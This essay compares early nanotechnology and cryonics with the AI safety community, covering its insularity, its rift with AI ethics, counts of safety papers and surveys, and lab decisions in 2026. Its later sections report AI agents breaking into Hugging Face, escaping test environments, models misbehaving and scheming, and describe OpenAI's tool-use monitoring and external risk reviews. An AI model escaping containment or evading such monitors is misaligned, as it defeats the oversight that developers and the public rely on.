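In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about molecule-sized machines called "assemblers". These would position reactive molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler promised abundance and very long lives, and warned that replicating machines could threaten life on Earth. He co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology.

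Muehlhauser thinks early supporters of assemblers and of cryonics harmed themselves by seeking a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and by being dismissive of the scientists closest to them. Chemists resented the attention given to something with no experiments behind it, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money.

Drexler only partly fits the first half of this description. He had published a technical paper in 1981, five years before the popular book, and his 1992 book *Nanosystems* is full of calculations, but he lacked experiments. Salon (2003) reported industry lobbyist Mark Modzelewski's view that the Foresight Institute educated people and gave out prizes but had done no hard research on whether assemblers could work.

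For a while, seeking popularity seemed like a good strategy. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes Drexler arriving alone at the US Senate in June 1992, at his own expense, with 50 copies of his testimony in a cardboard box. Richard Smalley, a chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and said it started his work in nanotechnology.

By 2001 Smalley was Drexler's most prominent critic. He argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers and accused Smalley of misrepresenting his work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the full exchange in a news magazine for chemists.

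Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes, which bring molecules together without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water could make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would direct conveyors and arms to push molecules together in the right positions, which would also prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that Drexler was living in a "pretend world". He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

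Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled whether Drexler's machines would work. Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water, because chemists had been running some of them in other liquids since the 1980s. But refuting an objection is much easier than showing that a machine would work. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he set out his ideas in detail. That argument wrongly puts the burden of proof on Drexler's critics, because a funding agency needs some reason to expect success.

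### The money goes to other people

The US government did pay for nanotechnology. Muehlhauser dates its national programme to 2003, under President George W. Bush, but the historian McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, dates it to 2000, under Bill Clinton. Two days after the magazine published the exchange, Bush signed a law extending the programme. American agencies have spent more than $40 billion on the programme since 2001, nearly all of it on chemistry, materials and electronics at a very small scale.

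Drexler had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, and researchers applied it to work they might have done anyway. The number of US National Science Foundation grants with titles beginning with "nano" rose from at most a few dozen around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003. By then Drexler was calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. The New Atlantis claimed that lawmakers still had his vision in mind when they talked about the industrial potential of nanotechnology, in which case his publicity helped raise money for people who thought he was wrong.

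These people also had a motive to keep him at a distance. Baum notes that Smalley thought talk of dangerous replicators threatened public support for the whole field. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin argue that both men were trying to define what counted as nanotechnology, and that trade magazines made the split worse by turning a set of open questions into two opposed camps. This influenced which research received support.

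The National Research Council gave Drexler's idea a fairer hearing in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the national programme. According to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the reviewers called his calculations "visionary engineering analysis" and suggested small experiments to test the main principles. Foresight welcomed this. Scientists have since built simple molecular machines and folded DNA into precise shapes, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

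### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It also began with a popular book, Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and by early 1967 a cryonics organization had frozen its first customer. Fifty years later, only about 250 people had been frozen.

Cryonics is close to cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures. Cryobiologists can freeze sperm and embryos and thaw them alive, but preserving a whole organ is much harder because ice forms inside it. They resented being associated with cryonics. According to Muehlhauser's summary of an account by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, denied promotion in professional societies to colleagues with links to cryonics, and threatened to boycott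 the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

Darwin was a party to the quarrel, but other evidence supports part of the story. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its rules so that it could refuse or suspend members who promoted freezing the dead for later revival. The cryobiologists also had better reasons than wounded pride, since it had emerged in 1979 that a Californian cryonics society had let nine bodies thaw in a cemetery vault while some relatives believed the bodies were still frozen.

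Cryonics sympathizers who produced results could have friendlier relations with the established field. Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics, developed ways to cool organs into a glass-like state without ice while working at a company partly funded by cryonics supporters. In 2009 his team reported that a rabbit had lived on a kidney cooled and rewarmed this way. The Society for Cryobiology later made him a fellow.

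### Bad relations or weak claims?

Muehlhauser concedes that the "questionable feasibility" of assemblers and revival may entirely explain why these fields stayed small. If antagonizing neighbouring fields keeps a field small, it should have done the same to another of his cases, law and economics, the movement behind Henry Manne's courses for judges. Douglas Baird, a former dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write that everything people said about it was 100% wrong. The family lawyers would answer that they were only 80% wrong. Yet law and economics was becoming part of mainstream legal scholarship by the 1980s.

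Yann LeCun was rude about theorists who preferred convex models, and within a few years most of machine learning was using his methods. Bioethicists also annoyed many doctors. Both offered something people could use at once, whether an argument, a program or a textbook. Drexler and Ettinger instead asked scientists to believe in a result that was decades away, if it was possible at all. The weakness of their claims therefore seems to explain most of the difference in how the established fields received them.

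A new field's relations with the established one probably still matter when nobody can yet test its claims. The 2006 review suggested small experiments that chemists could have run ten years earlier at little cost, and somebody might have been willing to try them if the dispute had been less bitter. Bioethics also had the advantage that its claims, such as that patients should decide about their own treatment, may be wrong but could not be disproved by experiment.

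Like Drexler, who later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, the safety community first reached the public before it had many technical results, through Yudkowsky's essays and fiction and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some of its members also had little respect for mainstream researchers. Despite these habits, it grew larger than cryonics, partly because some members learned to write for the established field, as in "Concrete Problems", but mainly because very capable AI arrived. Governments then wanted advice on a subject the established field had neglected, which put the safety community in a position closer to that of the bioethicists.

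### Is AI safety insular?

The safety community still tends to work apart from the established field. Transformer describes a community that trains, funds and publishes its own researchers, often without involving a university or a conference. Many post their findings first, or only, on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the latter, because existing members must first come to trust the applicant.

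The safety community depends on a few funders, which carries risks in any field, and its personal ties are close. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and several METR researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. People at the companies have friends, partners and colleagues among those who are supposed to check them. Transformer's sources thought that people mostly handle these ties in good faith, but the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, and a few ideas can come to dominate because everybody hears them from friends.

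David Krueger, a Montreal professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. He reported in 2023 that they tended to give three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. He also warned that some confident claims on LessWrong led established academics to conclude that its users knew very little.

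Defenders of this way of working mainly cite its speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compares to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, points out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may see writing papers as a waste of time. Reviewers are also overworked, and some now have a chatbot do the review. Forum posts, by contrast, can get detailed and good-natured criticism within days.

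Keeping some distance from a dismissive field can also protect an unpopular idea. Deep learning researchers held their own summer schools for years before most of their colleagues took them seriously. But they kept submitting to NIPS, and their methods won on a benchmark that other people had built.

Speed justifies posting a result early but not failing to submit it afterwards, since mainstream researchers do both. Not knowing how to write a paper is largely a separate problem. Of Krueger's three reasons, the belief that all the right people are already in the community does the most damage to anyone trying to change a field, because the people they need to persuade are outside that community.

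### Scheming and the apes

Insularity can also lead researchers to see what they expect. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, argues that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and described behaviour in terms of human intentions.

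In the best-known ape study, Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had a young chimpanzee called Nim taught sign language. Terrace at first thought that Nim was forming sentences, but he changed his mind after watching the videotapes. In 1979 he reported that Nim mostly copied signs the teacher had just made, and that Nim's utterances did not grow longer and more complex as a child's do. The longest consisted of 16 signs, all about wanting an orange. Funding for such research soon dried up.

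Transformer quotes the paper's explanation of why AI safety runs the same risk. Papers on "rogue" AI come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already argued such systems were near. Worried people may read too much into an ambiguous result. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

Their criticism of the methods was fair, but AI researchers can answer it much better than Terrace could. He had one chimpanzee, while an AI researcher can copy a model, change one thing and run the same test thousands of times. Højmark and colleagues did this when they trained two copies of o3 to hold opposite beliefs about what their grader wanted, a kind of control that ape research lacked. The worry about who does the research is harder to answer, since a community can run careful experiments and still choose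 only those likely to confirm its fears. But Terrace corrected his field even though he had wanted Nim to succeed, so insiders can sometimes do this.

### The division from AI ethics

AI ethics researchers are the safety community's most obvious allies, since they also work on harm from AI. They study present problems such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of data labelers, and many publish at FAccT, the conference that grew out of the fairness workshops. The two groups have often been hostile to each other.

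*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. For the paper, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first with lists of keywords and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

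They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% for ethics researchers'. The total is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the total but lowers the figure for each camp. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so the share within one camp is

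$$\frac{277+214}{277+214+100} = 83.1\%$$

If the same people had chosen partners without regard to camp, the share would have been about 51%.

The division is real, but probably less clean than the study suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used both kinds of keyword. The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation left these authors out or assigned each of them to one camp, and they are the people most likely to connect the two. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few authors connect the network, since the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so it mostly reflects how scientists collaborate in general. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

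People in AI ethics object to AI safety mainly because they see it as a distraction. They argue that money, talent and public attention are limited, and that devoting them to a speculative catastrophe postpones justice for people whom AI systems already harm. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause as common ground, but Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors publicly criticised the letter for dwelling on imagined future minds and ignoring the companies doing harm now.

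Safety researchers answer that waiting until a catastrophe has victims would be too late, and that a catastrophe would also hurt the groups the critics want to protect. Some evidence contradicts the charge of distraction, at least for the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Those who read about extinction became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Budgets are more limited than people's capacity for worry, however, and the experiments did not test whether a foundation or a government would divide its money differently.

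Safety researchers complain that recommendations from AI ethics can be too vague for an engineer to act on. An engineer cannot tell from a call for "justice", for example, what to change in a model. The complaint is sometimes justified, but Buolamwini and Gebru's test of face-analysis programs was specific enough for companies to improve their products quickly. The penalties for side effects in "Concrete Problems" were precisely defined, yet they were mostly used only in simulations.

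### Building bridges through shared problems

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways in which the camps deal with each other. They can attack each other, refuse to discuss the disagreement, share a conference while holding separate sessions, or state their disagreements openly and look for problems that both sides need to solve. The paper recommends the last approach and does not try to merge the two communities or reconcile their moral views.

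They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers to find such problems. Researchers in both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, why benchmarks mislead, how models behave when conditions change, and how to learn what people value, but often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that somebody refused a loan can appeal, while a safety researcher wants one to catch a fault before it does harm. Each field also has methods the other could borrow. In the safety papers, researchers almost never involved the people a system affects in its design, which is common in AI ethics. In the ethics papers, they did not examine a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

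The abstracts of safety papers have become more similar to those of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that researchers may be using the same AI tools to write. The comparison is also weakened by having one person classify all the papers. The ethics papers came from two peer-reviewed conferences, while many of the safety papers came from the websites of laboratories, including Google's and Meta's, so some of the differences may be between academic and company research.

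Sharing tools has worked at least once. Mitchell and Gebru's model card came from AI ethics, and AI companies based their system cards on it without anyone first having to settle which harms matter most. Those system cards now cover the safety community's concerns too.

This approach will not resolve some disputes, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. If a company publishes a model's full parameters, outsiders can check it for bias without asking permission, but anybody can also remove its safeguards. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could agree on every fact about such a model and still disagree about whether the company should release it.

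## How far mainstream machine learning has changed

The amount of safety research depends on who counts it, because the safety and ethics camps would classify the same papers differently. The most detailed count of conference papers uses a narrow definition close to the safety community's own. For this count, a language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 into four classes: the safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as being about the safety of advanced AI.

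| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 percentage excludes NeurIPS because it meets in December. This probably makes little difference, since safety's share has been similar at all three conferences.

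The growth of the conferences explains only about 31 of the 990 extra safety papers, because safety would have had about 40 papers in 2026 if it had kept its 2019 share. Eleven out of twelve papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026 were still not about safety.

### What the papers are about

The language model also gave each safety paper one main subject.

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
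|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training, such as RLHF | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to mislead a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a model could do if it tried) | 9 | 0.4% |
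| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Six other subjects | 111 | 5% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The safety community's most distinctive fear is that a capable model could secretly work against its developers. Scheming, control and model organisms, the subjects closest to this fear, together make up 48 papers, or 2%. The true number is somewhat higher, because a paper that uses interpretability to catch a lying model may be counted only under interpretability. The count also leaves out workshops, forums and company websites, where much of this research appears.

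A title and abstract do not always reveal what a paper is about, and the line between safety and reliability is fuzzy. The growth multiple is especially uncertain because the 2019 count was only nine papers. If the language model missed another nine that year, perhaps because authors then used different words, safety's share grew about 12-fold instead of 25-fold. Authors also have more reason to use the word "safety" now that conferences list it as a subject area. Some of the increase may therefore be relabelled work on robustness, the same problem that Open Philanthropy suspected among the grants of 2015. Relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the increase, since hardly anyone could have written a paper on chatbot safeguards in 2019 under any name.

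### A broader definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, counts journal articles as well as conference articles, and uses a broader definition of safety. Semafor reports that ETO included subjects such as bias as well as existential risk, and defined a safety article as one experts would consider highly relevant, which leaves a lot to judgement. To apply this definition at scale, ETO wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used these to label a large set of articles, then trained a classifier on the labelled articles.

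ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and says they make up 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The narrow count for the three conferences in those years is 585 papers, about a hundredth as many.

The two counts also show different rates of growth. The annual number of American articles in ETO's data rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and the Chinese number by 365%. Papers on the safety of advanced AI at the three conferences multiplied by 41. American researchers were evidently already doing plenty of work on safety in the broad sense in 2019, so the newer development is that the most prestigious conferences now accept work on the safety of advanced AI. Safety was still a small subject even on the broad definition. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives ETO's figure for 2017 to 2022, and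 ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* kept that description after adding data for 2023, despite an especially big jump that year.

A third count comes close to the narrow one. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that 3,483 of 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, or 3.4%, were at least partly about safety, compared with 3.2% in the narrow count for the same years. Some of this agreement must be luck, because Roytburg and Miller included language-processing conferences and left out ICML and NeurIPS for 2025. But the agreement makes it less likely that the result came from one model's unusual way of classifying safety papers.

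### Who wrote the new papers

Affiliations and acknowledgments reveal some of the safety community's part in this growth. A second search of the safety papers looked there for organisations, training programmes and funders on a list of those active in safety. In 2019 five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026 it was 150 of the 954 papers with a full text to search. The directly linked share of the growth is therefore

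$$\frac{150-5}{954-9}=\frac{145}{945}\approx 15\%$$

The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for this raises the figure only from 15% to 17%. The list also includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff appear on 107, 74 and 51 safety papers, so part of the 15% comes from companies studying their own products. Across all years, authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and thanked no other philanthropic funder in more than ten.

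Direct links miss most of the ways one researcher influences another. A professor who read "Concrete Problems" as a student has no reason to acknowledge it in 2026, and anyone can download HarmBench without mentioning who paid for it. Many of the 457 papers on alignment training build on RLHF, which came from safety researchers. Former MATS fellows who now work at universities may also not mention the programme in their acknowledgments. On the other hand, a link does not prove that the money or the organisation made a difference. Open Philanthropy thought that 8 of the 37 grants made in 2015 had gone to people who might well have done similar work anyway.

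Suppose that a share $v$ of the 145 extra linked papers would have appeared without the safety community, and that a share $u$ of the 800 extra unlinked papers would not have. The community's share of the growth is then

$$\frac{145(1-v)+800u}{945}$$

If $v$ is 20%, roughly what the 2015 grants suggest, the result is 12% when $u$ is zero, 21% when $u$ is 10% and 55% when $u$ is 50%. The result depends mostly on $u$, which nobody has measured. Citations could give a rough estimate of $u$, since the safety community probably influenced a paper that tests its method on the community's benchmarks and cites the community's articles for the problem.

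### Why the growth came when it did

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Submissions for ICLR 2023 had closed two months earlier, and those for ICML 2023 closed two months later, too soon for most new projects. So 2024 was the first year in which almost every accepted paper could have been a response to ChatGPT, and safety's share jumped that year from 1.5% to 4.2%. The same cause could explain ETO's big jump in 2023 if some of its articles reached readers faster than conference papers do.

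There was no matching jump in the safety community's own efforts. It had been running workshops and giving out grants since 2015, while the number of papers rose from 9 a year to 48 by 2022. Its two famous letters and GPT-4 all came out in the spring of 2023, so their effects cannot be separated by timing.

The subjects of the papers are more informative. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and withstand attacks, and 53% of the safety papers are about alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards. If researchers had mainly been alarmed by how capable the models were becoming, more of them might have studied dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming, control or model organisms, which together account for 7%. Commercial need explains this mixture better than alarm does, although researchers were already studying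 attacks on image classifiers before companies sold chatbots. Neither explanation fits interpretability well, which spread largely because it was interesting and required few resources.

Better models also made the research easier. Before 2023, few academics could examine the internals of a good chatbot. Meta released its Llama models that year, and a student could then train one, attack it or study its internal activity without asking a company. Models kept improving, and safety's share rose by another 1.9 percentage points in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026, which suggests that the growth was more than a brief fashion after ChatGPT.

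Chatbots probably drew most of the new researchers into safety work, while the safety community supplied many of their questions and some of their tools. The safety community also contributed to the rise of chatbots, because RLHF, which it helped develop, was a large part of what made ChatGPT popular.

### What researchers say in surveys

The safety community wanted to change what researchers believe as well as what they study. AI Impacts, a research project with close ties to MIRI, has surveyed authors at the main conferences since 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a similar survey from 2019.

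| Survey | People invited | Replies | Wanted safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 (21%) | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 524 (17%) | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 (17%) | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | 70% |

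AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. It defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making AI more capable. Its examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research and work on existential risk. A respondent who wanted more interpretability but did not fear extinction could therefore answer "more".

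The low response rates are a bigger problem. If 70% of the 15% who replied in 2023 wanted more safety research, that is about one in ten of the people invited. If 45% of those who didn't reply felt the same way, the share among everyone invited would be just under half. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, though AI Impacts tried to reduce this bias in 2023 by paying respondents $50. A change between surveys is more reliable than any single percentage, if similar people replied each time.

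Most of the change in attitudes happened before 2019, a year in which the three main conferences accepted nine safety papers. Researchers seem to have approved of safety research for years before many of them did any. In the 2016 survey, about half of the respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but fewer than one in ten thought Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, as AI Impacts described it, was more valuable to work on than other problems in the field. By 2019, disapproval was probably not the main obstacle. Researchers needed problems they could work on, models to study and a reasonable chance of getting a paper accepted.

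The answers hardly changed after ChatGPT's release either. The 2022 survey closed a few months before the release and the 2023 survey took place almost a year after it, yet the share rose by only one percentage point. This may hide a real change, because respondents said how much priority they wanted "relative to" the present. Someone who wanted a little more safety research in both years had raised their target, because the amount of research had grown in between.

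Views about catastrophe were even steadier. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. These numbers depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median was 5%. When it asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%. Since the second event is one way for the first to happen, it cannot be more likely, so respondents probably had no settled number in mind.

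More recent surveys suggest that concern is common but has limits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the safety community's standard argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. An AAAI panel surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and about 70% opposed halting research on human-level AI until there was a way to fully control it. Both surveys came before the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

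### What companies publish

A survey respondent risks nothing by saying that society should do more safety research, and a university researcher who takes up the subject may even benefit. AI companies have more to lose. Outsiders can see little of what these companies do beyond what they publish.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from their titles whether 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers on Google DeepMind's website were about safety. Up to the end of 2025, safety's share was rising at OpenAI and, more slightly, at DeepMind, but clearly falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

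Anthropic may have been doing as much safety research as before while its product teams began to write more about products such as Claude Code. OpenAI published only about six of these posts a year on average, so one extra post on safety could move its share for a year by more than ten percentage points. The comparison between companies is less reliable than the trends within each company, because DeepMind lists academic papers and the other two choose what to put on a blog. Titles also don't show how much computing or staff time a project used.

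### OpenAI slows down

The clearest recent sacrifice came in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted the network and tool access of Astra, an upcoming model it had been testing, and stopped any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all earlier models had been one level lower.

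On 18 August OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller experiments. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), it introduced compulsory monitoring of its most capable models when they use tools. Work has to stop if the monitors raise an alarm that nobody can dismiss within 30 minutes. Sam Altman said monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the monitored models use. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes these changes as a shift of resources towards safety.

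Constantin suggests that OpenAI's slowdown in 2026 may have been the first time a leading laboratory slowed down because of what its own AI could do. But OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude in 2022, for the same reason. Both of those models were finished, while in 2026 OpenAI also interrupted training, which delays later models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites Astra's test results and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents as reasons to act. Constantin counts at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks. TechSpot raises the question of how far OpenAI was responding to US Senator Bernie Sanders, who had threatened Senate action if AI companies did not slow down. Sanders posted about this on 10 August, so his threat could have influenced the second announcement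 but probably not the first, three days earlier. The July statement by AI company employees may also have made it easier for managers to accept a delay, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

The first step followed rules in a framework that OpenAI originally wrote in 2023, when nobody could be sure the company would ever apply them to a valuable product. This is good evidence that a commitment made in advance can affect conduct, but it is less clear that the rules would have been enough without the embarrassment at Hugging Face. The delay was also fairly short, since the public had an Astra model within about fourteen weeks of the first announcement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it second in the world.

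### Anthropic's two lists

Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety after its own models misbehaved. In October, people argued publicly about whether Anthropic's conduct as a whole reflects such restraint. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* much of an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws.

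Amodei listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that helped safety but lost it money or political support. It had delayed its Mythos model, filtered questions about biology so strictly that some customers suffered, refused to sell to Chinese companies, and supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. On the other side, Calvin listed Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to stop training if it could not show that a model was safe, he noted, and had sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

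Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the safety policy needed flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Mowshowitz thinks the sacrifices on Amodei's list were real, although other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

The two lists are compatible, because Anthropic's strategy calls for both. Amodei describes it as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry and has much more influence if it is at the frontier. On this view, Anthropic, acting alone, can accept some lost revenue and a delay of a few months, but it should not give up its place among the leaders. A delay is also hard to interpret from outside. A company may keep a model to itself because it is dangerous, because it is too expensive to run for customers, or because it is more valuable as a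 research assistant than as a product.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk reports

A company also gives something up when it lets critics examine its work. Anthropic now publishes long reports on the risks from its models, and METR, the non-profit that introduced time horizons, has reviewed parts of them. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

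The next report came out in August and was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

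Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the most detailed outside criticism of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the confidential version made them think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

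The reviewers described their work as fairly lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic asked only for small changes to an unflattering review. This is a real change in conduct, since companies in most industries do not give critics a confidential document and let them publish their objections. But Anthropic chose to allow it, and could have vetoed or censored the review at any time.

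METR's next assignment had better terms: Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in documents for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

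Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The safety community has often given the same reason for secrecy, though here secrecy also protects trade secrets.

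Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had warned in September about relying on an evaluator's verdict. She argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might escape human control, and that companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify. She therefore thinks evaluators should publish their evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and competitors can copy what works. Financial auditors can issue a short verdict because accountants have agreed on rules for keeping books. AI safety has no such rules yet, so readers who see only a verdict have to trust the evaluator's judgement on questions where experts disagree.

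### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR was also at the centre of a dispute at OpenAI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) repeated reports that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

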